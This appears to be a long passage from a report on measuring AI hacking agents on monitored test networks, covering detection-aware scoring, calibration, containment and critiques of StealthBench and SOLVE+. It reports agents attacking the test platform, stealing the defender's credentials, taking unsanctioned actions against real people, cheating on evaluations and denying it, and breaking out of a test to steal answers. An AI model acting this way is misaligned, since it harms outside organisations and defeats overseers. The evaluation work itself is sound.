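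### Ordinary activity on the network

On a network without ordinary activity, a defender can simply block whatever raises an alert. The Swedish range has simulated employees who exchange email, open files and visit internal web pages on a schedule. An administrator also occasionally connects to other machines and runs commands on them, which is particularly useful because this kind of legitimate work looks most like an intrusion.

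To measure false alarms, the researchers ran the network for two-hour periods with no attacker, so any sign of an attack was false. The defender's software checked for new events every 30 seconds and matched them to a list of possible attack steps. At each check, the average chance of a false match was 1.7% per attack step without simulated users and 3.3% with them. A two-hour run has 240 checks, so each attack step would produce about 4 false matches without users and 8 with them.

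So about half of the false matches came from automatic activity, such as communication between machines, which continues when nobody is using them. Leaving out users makes the defender's job easier, but not trivial.

A test network needs users as well as decoys. Of the 156 machines in Liu and colleagues' ranges, 113 are off the attack path the builders intended. These machines slow the agent down, but they don't produce the varied traffic of people at work. Some ranges also have honeypots, which are fake services that employees have no reason to use, so an alert from one is nearly always real. Liu and colleagues say agents triggered honeypots repeatedly. A range with many honeypots and no users would therefore probably make these agents look much easier to catch than they would be in an ordinary company.

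Simulated users can also expose faults in the defence. In some runs on the Swedish range, the users switched machines back on after the defender had shut them down. In others, blocking a machine's traffic also stopped its alerts from reaching the defender. Sommestad lists both as possible bugs, and an evaluator would normally exclude those runs, but either could happen in a real company.

### What the agent is told

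Liu and colleagues' printed instructions for attacks inside a network encourage noisy behaviour. They tell the agent to "Iterate aggressively", to favour reaching many machines over gaining full control of one, and to use as much of its 500-step budget as possible. They don't mention monitoring. Some of the many log warnings that the researchers report may therefore come from agents following these instructions.

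But AI attackers may not be stealthy even when told to be. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues instructed their attacker to work slowly and blend in with normal traffic, yet it set off 4,157 alerts in 32 minutes on the military network. The researchers acknowledge that their results probably overstate how well the defenders would detect a quieter attacker. Similarly, none of Balassone and colleagues' attackers used the traditional concealment methods that several of the groups they imitated are known for.

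An instruction to be quiet also doesn't specify how much success the agent should give up to avoid detection. To test whether an agent can weigh success against detection, the evaluator should tell it that the network is monitored, what the reward for success and the penalty for detection are, and that it may stop at any time. The evaluator shouldn't tell it when checks happen or which actions raise alerts, since an intruder seldom knows these things.

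Running some campaigns without this information and some with it would show what the agent does by default and what it can do when it has a reason to be careful. If informed agents are caught much less often, the uninformed runs understate the danger from an attacker who writes good instructions.

The attacker has to be able to stop without an operator telling it to carry on. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' attacker paused during long sessions, an operator sent it the message "continue". That made sense because they were measuring how far the agent could get. In a test that penalizes detection, however, a pause might mean that the agent has judged further attempts too risky, and the message would override that decision.

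### Calibrating the range with human testers

Defenders on even a carefully built test network may catch intruders far more or less often than defenders at a real company. The median time to detection in Balassone and colleagues' runs was 30 minutes, about 1/670 of the 14-day median dwell time in Mandiant's investigations. The agents may have been unusually noisy, or the defenders unusually alert. The attack was also compressed into a few hours, and the network may have had too little ordinary activity to hide it.

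To help separate these explanations, the evaluator can hire experienced penetration testers, who break into networks with the owner's permission, and give them the same starting point, objective and defender as the agent. If the testers are also caught within half an hour, the range is probably too sensitive. If they last for days, the agent is probably noisy. The evaluator should count actions as well as hours, because people work more slowly than the agent.

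Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a test in which an AI system called ARTEMIS and ten human testers attacked the same university network of 8,000 machines. ARTEMIS outperformed nine of the ten humans. To calibrate a test network, an evaluator would also need to record how often each attacker was detected.

The evaluator can then use the human results to link the range to field data. Suppose the range's defender stops human testers in 80% of runs, while the evaluator estimates from real intrusions that companies stop 20% of similar attacks. With a constant hazard rate, a detection chance *x* corresponds to a total hazard of −ln(1 − *x*) over the attack. This is 1.61 on the range and 0.22 in the field, so the field hazard is about 14% of the range's. If the range's defender stops the agent in 50% of runs, the agent's total hazard there is 0.69. Multiplying by 0.14 gives a field hazard of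 0.096, which corresponds to a 9% chance of being stopped at a real company.

This correction isn't an established method. It assumes that the range exaggerates the risk equally for people and agents. That will be wrong if the range's detection rules are especially good at detecting rapid scanning and the agent scans more than people do. The 20% would also be a rough estimate. Still, reporting the 50% alone would be worse, because readers would probably mistake it for a real company's detection rate.

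Alert rates give a second check that doesn't depend on the attacker. The evaluator can run the range without an attack, count the alerts per machine per day, and compare the result with figures from a real security operations centre. If the range produces a tenth as many alerts, its analysts or AI defender will have unrealistically long to examine each one, and the evaluator should add background activity before testing any agent.

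The automated defender also needs to be compared with human defenders. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), five people with experience in log analysis did the same job as the automated defenders on the Swedish range. They saw alerts on a dashboard and could take only the predefined actions. Three of them faced an attacker that took the fastest route to its target, and two faced one that explored more widely. A comparison with so few people can reveal a badly unrealistic defender, but not a small difference in performance between an automated defender and a person.

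### Containing the agent

A defender can make an agent harder to contain, because a blocked agent may look for routes outside the test. In one run by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, an attacker that couldn't reach its intended targets began attacking the platform that hosted the test network, the management network and the defender's own machine. In another run, the attacker and defender shared a management machine, where the attacker found administrator passwords in the defender's instructions and used them to get past the defences. The researchers then moved the two agents to separate machines and told the attacker what was off limits.

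Open internet access makes such behaviour dangerous to outsiders. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge on two ranges. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

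AISI had left the internet open so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters. Mistakes in some prompts led agents to believe that the challenge had no solution within its intended limits. The behaviour also occurred in runs with correct instructions, so the mistakes don't fully explain it. The agents used access that AISI had given them for another purpose, rather than escaping from a locked environment.

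AISI also had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July 2026, but the institute's general security monitoring didn't detect it until 28 July. Staff then contained it within about an hour.

Open internet access also made the measurements less reliable. One agent left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Restoring the range between runs doesn't remove what an agent left on a public website, so those runs were no longer independent.

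AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. By October it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reviewed how it designs tests, and it could resume most of the paused tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If agents need tools from the internet, an evaluator can put copies inside the range, which removes the main reason to keep it connected.

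A test network with a defender needs two monitoring systems. The simulated company runs one, which the agent may attack as it would a real company's. The evaluator runs the other to record every action and to stop the run if the agent leaves the test network, so the agent must have no way to reach it. In 8 of Balassone and colleagues' 10 runs on the company network, the attacker took over a security tool that the defender relied on. An evaluator whose only records came from that tool could not have reliably told what the agent had done.

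## Scoring runs so that noisy attempts count against the agent

A monitored test network records the agent's actions and the alerts they raise. Balassone and colleagues collected logs from both attacker and defender after every session and noted what first revealed the attacker, such as a known attack pattern or an odd login. An evaluator then has to turn these records into a score.

### An invented set of run logs

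Suppose model X attacks a simulated company ten times. Each run starts from a fresh copy of the network and lasts at most 12 hours. Monitoring software logs the alerts, but nobody responds. Afterwards, analysts triage the alerts and mark the first one in each run that would have made them act. Their response would take effect an hour after that alert.

| Run | How it ended | Alerts | Alert that would draw a response | Result with a response |
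|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solved at 4 h | 0 | – | Success, undetected |
| 2 | Solved at 8 h | 2 | – | Success, undetected |
| 3 | Solved at 5 h | 3 | 2 h | Stopped at 3 h |
| 4 | Solved at 9 h | 7 | 4 h | Stopped at 5 h |
| 5 | Solved at 7 h | 1 | 6.5 h | Success, response too late |
| 6 | Time limit, 12 h | 1 | – | Unfinished, undetected |
| 7 | Time limit, 12 h | 9 | 1 h | Stopped at 2 h |
| 8 | Gave up at 10 h | 4 | 5 h | Stopped at 6 h |
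| 9 | Time limit, 12 h | 0 | – | Unfinished, undetected |
| 10 | Gave up at 11 h | 0 | – | Failure, undetected |

To fill in the last column, the evaluator ignores everything the agent did after the response. X solved five runs, but a defender would have stopped two of them first. X's runs therefore count as three successes, four stopped runs, and three with neither outcome.

A weaker model, Y, also makes ten attempts. It solves three, raising no alerts in two and one harmless alert in the third. Of its seven failures, the defender would have stopped one, and the other six go undetected.

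### Four ways to score them

The simplest score is the clean success rate, the share of runs that are both successful and undetected. X gets 20%, from runs 1 and 2, and Y gets 30%. This score suits an attacker who has one try and must not leave anyone looking for them. It requires no assumptions about how bad detection is for the attacker. But it treats all failures alike, so two agents with the same number of clean successes get the same score even if one is detected more often when it fails.

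Campaign success does count loud failures, because each one can use up the attacker's remaining tries. The evaluator can estimate it from independent runs much as Chen and colleagues estimated pass@k. Of *n* runs, let *S* succeed before any response, let the defender stop *B*, and let *N* end with neither. Then

estimated campaign success = *S*/(*S* + *B*) × [1 − C(*N*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)].

The bracket is the chance that *k* runs drawn from the log include at least one success or stop. The fraction is the chance that the first of these is a success. This estimator isn't established, but like Chen and colleagues' estimator, it is unbiased because it averages over every possible choice and order of *k* runs. When *B* = 0, it becomes their formula. For *k* = 5, it gives 3/7 (0.43) for X and 0.73 for Y.

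If the evaluator ran whole campaigns instead of independent runs, the formula is unnecessary, and the share of campaigns that succeeded is the estimate.

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) uses the same mathematics as the constant-chance version of this formula to calculate the chance that an agent breaks out of its permitted scope before it finishes or stops. In one of Bouke's examples, finishing and breaking out are equally likely on every attempt. If both chances are 1%, the agent breaks out within ten attempts 9% of the time. If both are 10%, it does so 45% of the time. The ratio of *S* to *B* therefore doesn't determine the outcome by itself.

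Neither of these scores depends on what the attacker stands to lose. A third score subtracts a penalty for each stopped run:

penalised success = (*S* − (*L*/*G*) × *B*) / *n*.

The penalty comes from the inspection game. Dividing the attacker's average payoff by *G* gives this score, so a positive score means that the attacker gains on average. With a penalty chosen by hand, such as half a point per alert, a positive score would not have this meaning. For X the score is 0.3 − 0.4*L*/*G*, which is positive only if the attacker's potential loss *L* is less than 0.75*G*. For Y the limit is 3*G*.

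The same logs can show how much monitoring would deter the attacker. Suppose *L* equals *G* and the defender reviews a share *q* of runs. X succeeds in 50% of the runs that nobody reviews, so its average payoff, in units of *G*, is

0.5(1 − *q*) + (0.3 − 0.4)*q* = 0.5 − 0.6*q*.

Reviewing 83% of runs brings this to zero. With Y, the payoff is 0.3 − 0.1*q*, which stays positive even if the defender reviews every run.

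In run 5, the attacker got the files, but the analysts saw the attack half an hour before it finished, so the score depends on what *L* represents. If *L* is the value of an exploit that the analysts can now study, the run should count as a success but still incur the penalty, which lowers X's score with *L* = *G* from −0.10 to −0.20. If *L* is only the loss of access to this company, no penalty applies, because the attacker already has the files.

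*Beyond Success Rate* uses a milder penalty for failed tries, but it tests defenders rather than attackers. Agents answered questions about a recorded intrusion. Each wrong answer revealed a hint, which reduced the points for a later correct answer. An agent that never found the answer scored zero, no matter how many hints it had used. A penalty for attackers has to work differently, because an attacker can lose more than the chance of success in a failed run.

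The last option is to plot a curve showing, for each number of alerts, the share of runs that succeeded with at most that many.

| Alerts allowed | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 20% |
| 1 | 20% | 30% |
| 2 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 40% | 30% |
| 7 or more | 50% | 30% |

This doesn't require judging which alert an analyst would act on. A company that investigates every alert can read the top row, and one whose analysts are overwhelmed can read further down. *Beyond Success Rate* plots the same kind of curve for money. With a limit of $0.80 per try, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.1% of the CTF tasks in Cybench, and with $2.10 it solved 86.4%. GPT-5.5 gained less than three percentage points from the extra money. Testing at a single limit would not have shown that the increase helped DeepSeek V4 Flash much more.

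A reader who knows how often alerts lead to a timely response can reduce the curve to one score per agent. If each alert independently has a 10% chance of ending the run, a success that raised *m* alerts counts as 0.9ᵐ of a success. X then succeeds in 39% of runs and Y in 29%. At 30% per alert, Y leads by 27% to 26%. The curve's weakness is that it counts all alerts equally, unless the evaluator weights them by severity, as StealthCup's organisers did.

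| Score | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Runs solved, ignoring alerts | 50% | 30% |
| pass@5, ignoring alerts | 0.996 | 0.92 |
| Clean success | 20% | 30% |
| Campaign success, *k* = 5 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Penalised success, *L* = *G*/2 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Penalised success, *L* = *G* | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| Solved with no alerts | 10% | 20% |
| Solved with at most three alerts | 40% | 30% |

X wins whenever the score ignores alerts or tolerates several of them. If a report has room for only one number, campaign success is probably the best choice because it accounts for failures and doesn't require guessing the attacker's finances. The curve is better when readers' security teams differ greatly.

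### Cutting a run at the response

All the scores except the curve depend on where the evaluator cuts the runs, and so on how quickly the defender responds. For model X the assumed delay matters a great deal:

| Time from alert to response | Successes | Stopped runs | Campaign success, *k* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5 | 0.29 |
| 1 hour | 3 | 4 | 0.43 |
| 8 hours | 5 | 1 | 0.83 |
| No response | 5 | 0 | 0.996 |

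One set of runs can produce the whole table, which is the main attraction of scoring from logs.

*Beyond Success Rate* used this method for its cost curves. Its researchers applied a lower spending limit to completed runs and counted a run as failed once it crossed the limit. They call the results descriptive, not a substitute for new runs. Their agents didn't know about the limit, so a lower one probably wouldn't have changed what they did before reaching it. Cutting a run at a response similarly assumes that, until then, the agent acted as it would have with a defender present.

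That condition can fail in several ways. An agent that believes nobody is watching may take risks it would otherwise avoid, so we can't tell from its logs how it behaves when it expects a defender. A live defender may also make small changes before the main response, such as resetting one password, that would alter the agent's path. And an analyst who closes an early alert could still act faster on the next one because of it, an effect that triage after the event may not reproduce.

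The response may not end the attack either. In Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' test on a company network, the AI defender delayed the attacker but didn't keep it out of the login system. An evaluator who instead ran the attack without a defender, and ended the run when a defender would first have responded, would have wrongly recorded the attack as stopped.

Cutting logs therefore underestimates an agent that recovers well from a block and overestimates one that a suspicious analyst would have caught earlier. The method is most reliable when the defender's response is fast and complete, such as when software disconnects the compromised machine and leaves the agent with no other way in.

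### Runs that end before anything happens

Runs 6 and 9 ended because the evaluator's time ran out. X had neither succeeded nor drawn a response, and nobody knows which would have come first. Statisticians call such an observation censored, meaning that the event takes longer than the period of observation by an unknown amount. Run 10 is different because the agent gave up, so a longer limit wouldn't have changed the result.

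Evaluators often don't record the difference. Of the 102 agent-safety evaluations that Bouke examined, 79 did not separate running out of budget from failure, and only 26 treated a safe stop as a separate outcome. Merging these outcomes doesn't make the overall success rate wrong at the limit used in the test. But to estimate what would happen with a longer limit, an evaluator needs to know which runs were still going when they reached the limit.

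After the cuts, X's ten runs contain 70 hours of activity, in which it succeeded three times, met a response four times and gave up once. If these rates stayed constant for another 12 hours, runs 6 and 9 would each have about a 28% chance of success and a 37% chance of a response. Doubling the time limit would therefore raise X's success rate from 30% to about 36%, and the share of stopped runs from 40% to about 47%.

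Medical statistics has well-tested methods for data of this kind, and researchers have begun to apply them to AI agents. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how many steps agents took before claiming a reward, and treated those that hadn't claimed by step 20 as censored. It used the Kaplan–Meier method, which multiplies the chances of getting through each successive period. If 5 of 100 patients die in the first year and 10 of the remaining 95 die in the second, the estimated chance of surviving both years is 0.95 × 85/95, or 85%.

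The method needs care when a run can end in more than one way. Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2004), in *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis*, give the example of patients who die of something else before developing a disease. Marking such a patient as censored treats the death like the end of the study, as if the patient could still have developed the disease later. This overestimates how many people get the disease. Like death in this example, a defender's response ends the agent's chance of success.

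In X's logs, the error would almost remove the defender. Suppose an evaluator marks the four stopped runs as censored at the time of the response. The successes come at 4, 7 and 8 hours, when 8, 5 and 4 runs are still going. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the chance of no success is

7/8 × 4/5 × 3/4 = 0.525,

which implies that X succeeds 47.5% of the time. The true share is 30%. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* explains that such an estimate has been read as the event's probability in an ideal world without the competing events. Here that is a world without a defender, and the figure is indeed close to the 50% that X achieved when nobody responded.

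To correct this, the evaluator takes each time at which a run succeeds and finds the chance that a run is still going just before then, counting successes, responses and surrenders all as endings. The evaluator multiplies that chance by the share of surviving runs that succeed at that time, then adds up the results. At 4 hours, the calculation is 0.8 × 1/8 = 0.10. The successes at 7 and 8 hours add 0.10 each, for the correct total of 30%. Counting the successes would have been enough for logs this simple, but the method also works when runs have different time limits.

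Bouke points out that the time limit must be fixed in advance. If an operator ends a run because the agent seems stuck, the runs that continue are the more promising ones, so treating the stopped runs as censored overstates the agent's success. If the agent knows how much time it has, it may also take more risks near the end, so estimates may not carry over to a different limit.

Extending the estimates beyond the longest run requires the stronger assumption that the rates stay constant. Earlier analyses of AI agents suggested that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce this pattern even if the risk on every task is constant. The agents fail early on the hard tasks, so the longest runs are mostly on easy ones. The risk of detection could likewise appear to fall during a run if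 some test networks have much better monitoring than others. Repeated runs on each network help to distinguish this effect from a real fall in risk, because runs on the same network will tend to have the same result if the networks differ.

Longer runs may also differ from shorter ones from the start. In four experiments with two openly available models, Zhao found that asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the steps that the longer and shorter tasks shared. The tasks were artificial and unrelated to hacking, but the result is still a reason not to treat the first 12 hours of a two-day attack as equivalent to a 12-hour attack.

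### StealthBench

The largest published set of clean success rates comes from StealthBench, which Dawson and Wood released in July 2026. They based its 14 tasks on 11 incidents in real security testing, in which AI agents had found genuine flaws but had handled the work badly, for example by leaking a password or deleting a customer's data. Each task is a small, deliberately flawed web service with a hidden flag, which the agent can reach by a careful route or a reckless one.

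Eight models made 771 valid runs of up to 50 turns each. Three AI judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3) read the full record of each run and compared it with written criteria for that task. A run failed on stealth if at least two of them said so. The criteria fall into six groups:

- leaking passwords and other credentials
- destructive actions
- setting off the target's defences
- leaving identifying marks in the target's records
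- mixing working notes into reports and other deliverables
- unnecessary activity

The agents solved the task in 527 runs (68.4%), cleanly in 338 (43.8%) and recklessly in 189 (24.5%). The last column below shows the clean rate recalculated from the published results for each task, with all 14 tasks weighted equally.

| Model | Runs | Solved | Solved cleanly | Solved recklessly | Clean rate, equal weights |
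|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 117 | 81.2% | 53.8% | 27.4% | 45% |
| Kimi K3 | 99 | 91.9% | 52.5% | 39.4% | 44% |
| GLM 5.2 | 119 | 86.6% | 50.4% | 36.1% | 43% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 112 | 65.2% | 41.1% | 24.1% | 35% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 70 | 47.1% | 40.0% | 7.1% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 | 58.6% | 35.7% | 22.9% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69 | 63.8% | 34.8% | 29.0% | 34% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 115 | 40.9% | 34.8% | 6.1% | 30% |

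Dawson and Wood overstate the problem when they conclude that even the best model fails to operate stealthily on nearly half its runs. Claude Opus 4.8 missed a clean success in 46.2% of its runs, but that figure includes the 18.8% in which it didn't solve the task. It solved the task recklessly in the other 27.4%.

The equal-weight column differs because the models didn't run every task equally often. Service errors led to extra runs, and Opus 4.8 had more of these runs on tasks it usually solved cleanly. With equal weights, its lead over Nemotron 3 Ultra shrinks from 14 percentage points to 5.

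A clean success rate doesn't account for how often an agent solves tasks recklessly. GPT-5.6 Sol and Trinity Large Thinking both had a clean success rate of 34.8%, but Sol solved tasks recklessly in 29.0% of its runs and Trinity in only 6.1%. If every reckless solution led to a detection that lost the attacker as much as a clean success gained, Sol would score 0.06 and Trinity 0.29. This comparison is still incomplete because the main results don't show how often the models were reckless in runs they failed to solve, and campaign success depends on those runs too. Dawson and Wood have published the run records and verdicts, so another evaluator could calculate that rate.

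The results describe what the models do by default. The instructions were to investigate the service, demonstrate any flaw and recover the flag, with no mention of stealth. A model that deletes accounts under those instructions might not do so if its operator asked for caution, so the clean rates don't put an upper limit on what a careful attacker could get from the same models. The test software also required Sol's reasoning to be turned off, which may partly explain its low score.

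All three judges were also among the models being tested, although the limitations section mentions only two. There is no obvious sign that this helped them. Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 came second and third, but Sol tied for last, and the judges weren't told which model had produced a record. All three agreed on 87.9% of the runs. The verdicts were therefore consistent, but the three models could make the same mistake about what a defender would notice. No human experts checked the verdicts.

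A harder problem is that several of the criteria concern harm or tidiness rather than the chance of detection. In one task, a project-management service lets an ordinary user make changes that should require more authority. An agent that created a new project passed, while one that changed an existing project failed. Changing an existing project does more damage, but monitoring software might record either action as the same kind of unauthorised change. Mixing working notes into a report is bad practice in a paid security test, but it would not set off an alarm on the target's network. Conversely, a run that looks careful to a judge could still match a detection rule.

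StealthBench had no defender and didn't compare the verdicts with alerts from endpoint detection software, which Dawson and Wood leave to future work, so its reckless rate doesn't estimate *d*. The rate is closer to a measure of professional conduct, which matters to a company that lets an AI agent test its systems. To measure detection, an evaluator could run the tasks on monitored machines and replace the judges' verdicts with the alerts that analysts would act on.

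A score based on alerts can depend on whether it counts what the agent does after its first success. In one of the recorded runs, Sol recovered the flag with a harmless request and then changed an existing project. An evaluator who stops counting at the first success would give that run full marks, which is fair only if the attacker doesn't need to stay hidden afterwards.

### SOLVE+ and the difficulty of staying hidden

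Irregular, which also measures evasion directly, includes stealth in a different kind of score, one that rates how hard an attack scenario is. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* (version 0.5) describes the system. Before testing any model, the test's designers split the scenario into steps and rate each one from 0 to 10 on five abilities: finding flaws, exploiting them, gathering information, deceiving people, and operational security, which covers evading defences and adapting to them. The scale refers to human skill, so scores below 4 are within reach of a newcomer and scores of 9 or more require top experts.

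If the five ratings are *c*₁ to *c*₅, the score for the step is

step score = ln(exp(*c*₁) + … + exp(*c*₅) − 4).

Subtracting 4 means that abilities rated 0 add nothing when at least one ability is needed. The exponentials make the highest rating dominate. In Irregular's example, a step needs exploit development at 3.0 and operational security at 1.9. Their exponentials are 20.1 and 6.7, and the three abilities rated 0 contribute 1 each. Subtracting 4 from the total leaves 25.8, and ln(25.8) is 3.2, so having to stay hidden raises the difficulty by only 0.2.

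The same formula combines the step scores into a scenario score. The designers then add one fifth of a separate rating for planning and coordination, which can contribute at most two points. Irregular illustrated this by scoring a ten-step imitation of APT29, a hacking group attributed to Russian intelligence. The total was 5.4, including 0.8 for planning. The two hardest steps scored 3.0 and 3.4, and stealth made almost no difference to either. Stealth accounted for most of the difficulty of another step, which scored only 0.8.

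This small addition is consistent with the campaign formula, in which the odds of success are the odds on one attempt divided by *d*, because the two measure different things. SOLVE+ rates how much skill a person needs for a task. Dividing by *d* shows how a particular agent's chances change when a defender can end the campaign. Forgetting a precaution can ruin an attack even when the precaution is easy to take.

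Suppose two agents both succeed on 30% of their attempts at the step that scored 3.2. A defender has a 50% chance of ending the campaign after each failure by the noisier agent, and a 5% chance after each failure by the quieter one. The SOLVE+ score is the same for both agents because it is assigned to the step. With no limit on attempts, the noisier agent succeeds in 46% of campaigns and the quieter one in 90%.

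SOLVE+ can also give stealth a large weight. If the step needed operational security at 6.0 and exploit development at 3.0, the score would be just over 6.0, nearly all of it from stealth. The formula gives most weight to the hardest requirement, while *d* affects the campaign odds in the same proportion however hard it is to avoid detection.

An evaluator can use the separate ratings to decide where to measure detection. Steps with a high rating for operational security need the most realistic monitoring, and a model that completes them undetected gives an unskilled user the most help. An easy step needs monitoring too if an alert there would end the attack. Irregular warned in an earlier version of the article that the single combined score "may be misleading" and recommended looking at the separate ratings. Stealth is another reason to keep the ratings separate, because adding 0.2 to the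 difficulty of a task the agent solved doesn't show whether anyone would have caught the agent.

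## Checking the result and reporting it

A score that includes detection depends on more assumptions than pass@k does, so it can be wrong in more ways. Errors can make an agent look more or less dangerous than it is. An evaluator who can't remove an error can still report its likely direction.

| Source of error | Agent's apparent danger | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too few runs | Too high or too low | Report a range, and add runs until it is narrow enough for the decision |
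| One average defender | Too low | Test several defenders and average the campaign results |
| Agent not asked or equipped to be discreet | Too low | Repeat some runs with instructions and suitable software |
| Refusals counted as failures | Too low | Exclude them and report their number |
| Cheating | Too high | Read the run records and repeat the run with the shortcut closed |
| Agent recognises the test | Too high or too low | Compare ranges with more and fewer signs of a test |
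| Attackers adapt to the score | Too low | Date the score and retest |
| Defenders adapt to the score | Too high | Date the score and retest |

### Too few runs

Suppose an evaluator tests model B, the quieter of the two hypothetical agents, on a fully monitored network until it has failed 12 times, and the defender catches none of these failures. At the usual 95% confidence level, *d*, the share of failures the defender catches, could be anywhere from 0 to 22%. This is because the defender would miss all 12 failures with probability (1 − *d*)¹², which is about 5% when *d* is 0.22.

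That range is too wide to be much use. If *d* were zero, B would succeed in every campaign with no limit on attempts. At B's true *d* of 0.05 it succeeds in 78% of them, and at 0.22 in only 45%. An evaluator would often get a range this wide, because an agent with B's *d* gets through 12 failures unnoticed 54% of the time.

| Failures, none detected | Highest *d* at 95% confidence | B's long-campaign success at that *d* |
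|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 0.28 |
| 12 | 22% | 0.45 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 0.65 |
| 59 | 5% | 0.78 |
| 299 | 1% | 0.95 |

B would need about 70 attempts to fail 59 times. If each attempt cost as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, the computing would cost about $12,000 in total, which a government institute can afford. At 15.4 hours each, the attempts would also occupy one copy of the range for about six weeks, and analysts would have to triage the alerts from every attempt.

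Comparing two agents takes more data than it may seem. Suppose the defender catches model A in 6 of 12 failures. At 95% confidence, A's *d* is then at least 25%, while model B's is at most 22%. Twelve failures each are therefore enough to show that A is more likely to be caught when it fails, but not that B is more dangerous, because at those two limits A would succeed in 63% of long campaigns and B in only 45%.

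Many of Dawson and Wood's published results for individual tasks come from even fewer runs, just five per model. A model with no clean success in five runs could still have a true rate of 45%, and one of Kimi K3's zeros comes from a single run. More runs of the same tasks would make these estimates more precise but wouldn't show how the models do on other tasks. Results varied widely between tasks, with no clean successes by any model on four of the 14 and only clean runs on another. More runs on one network likewise wouldn't show how the models do on others, so an evaluator with a fixed budget may learn more from adding a second range than from doubling the runs on the first.

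### One defender, and agents that weren't trying to hide

A test against one average defender tends to understate the danger across many companies. Suppose half of companies catch every failure and the other half catch none, so the average *d* is 0.5. Within ten attempts, model A succeeds against 30% of the first group and 97% of the second, or 64% overall. A test against a single defender with a *d* of 0.5 would give 46%. The evaluator should therefore calculate campaign success separately for a weak, a typical and a strong defender, then average the results.

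An agent that isn't told to be discreet, as in StealthBench, may also be much noisier than it needs to be. If instructions halved A's *d*, its success in long campaigns would rise from 0.46 to 0.63. But instructions may not help that much. Dawson and Wood report that in the real security tests their tasks are based on, agents made such mistakes even when told not to. In one recorded run, an agent described a harmless way to proceed and then didn't follow it.

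The agent's software can also prevent it from being careful. In StealthBench, the software cut off any command after 30 seconds, but some targets' rate limits required a 60-second wait. An agent that tried to wait in a single command would have failed because of the software's time limit. An evaluator should check that waiting and stopping are both possible before concluding that a model can't do them.

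Refusals should be handled separately because a model that refuses to attack raises no alerts. When Dawson and Wood first tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a content filter interfered so often that 50 of 70 runs contained no actions. They tested it again through another route and left out models that consistently refused. If an evaluator counted refusals at that rate as quiet failures by model B, B's success within ten attempts would appear to be 0.34 instead of 0.69. Those refusals would not limit a criminal who found a way around the filter.

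### Cheating and recognising the test

According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model the institute checked for cheating tried it in some hacking tests. AISI counts an action as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or against its rules. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, and probed the evaluation software for the answer. In one task that a setup mistake had made impossible, a model set off a real security alert by running code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems.

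Most shortcuts of this kind bypass the simulated network and its monitoring, so the logs show a success with no alerts. If model A took an undetected shortcut in one attempt in ten, its apparent success in long campaigns would rise from 0.46 to 0.54.

Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. When AISI asked, models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. AISI's staff read the run records behind its published results, and a second language model searches larger numbers of records for cheating. AISI treats that model's counts as lower limits because it can miss cases. Checking takes time and can't always make an affected result usable. AISI says cheating significantly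 affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models.

Some rule-breaking is still evidence of danger, because a real intruder is free to attack a neighbouring machine or a supplier. The evaluator should report these successes separately, since a defender may have had no chance to monitor that route. The evaluator should remove successes that relied on answer files or scoring software, which exist only in tests.

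Agents may also behave differently because they recognise that they are being tested. Dawson and Wood describe an incident in mid-2026 in which GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a hacking test called ExploitGym. The models then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers. They evidently knew they were taking a test, since they went looking for its answers.

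The effect on *d* is harder to predict. An agent that expects no real consequences may take risks it would otherwise avoid, which makes it look easier to catch. One that suspects its evaluators are watching may be unusually careful. An evaluator can test for these effects by running the same attack on two copies of a range that differ only in details such as the names of machines and documents. Background activity should be the same in both, because more of it would also help hide the attack.

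### Whether the discount gives false comfort

Even if the evaluator avoids all these errors, people can disagree about which score describes the danger. Within ten attempts, model A scores 97% without monitoring and 46% with it.

For a company with a good security team, the lower figure is closer to the truth, and using the higher one would more than double the apparent risk. Exaggerating the risk may also lead developers to add restrictions that hinder defenders. Dawson and Wood report that after the break-in at Hugging Face, safeguards at first stopped the company's staff from using commercial models to investigate.

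Many organisations are easier targets than that company. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. Neither source measures how well organisations monitor their systems, but those that leave credentials exposed probably don't check their alerts closely.

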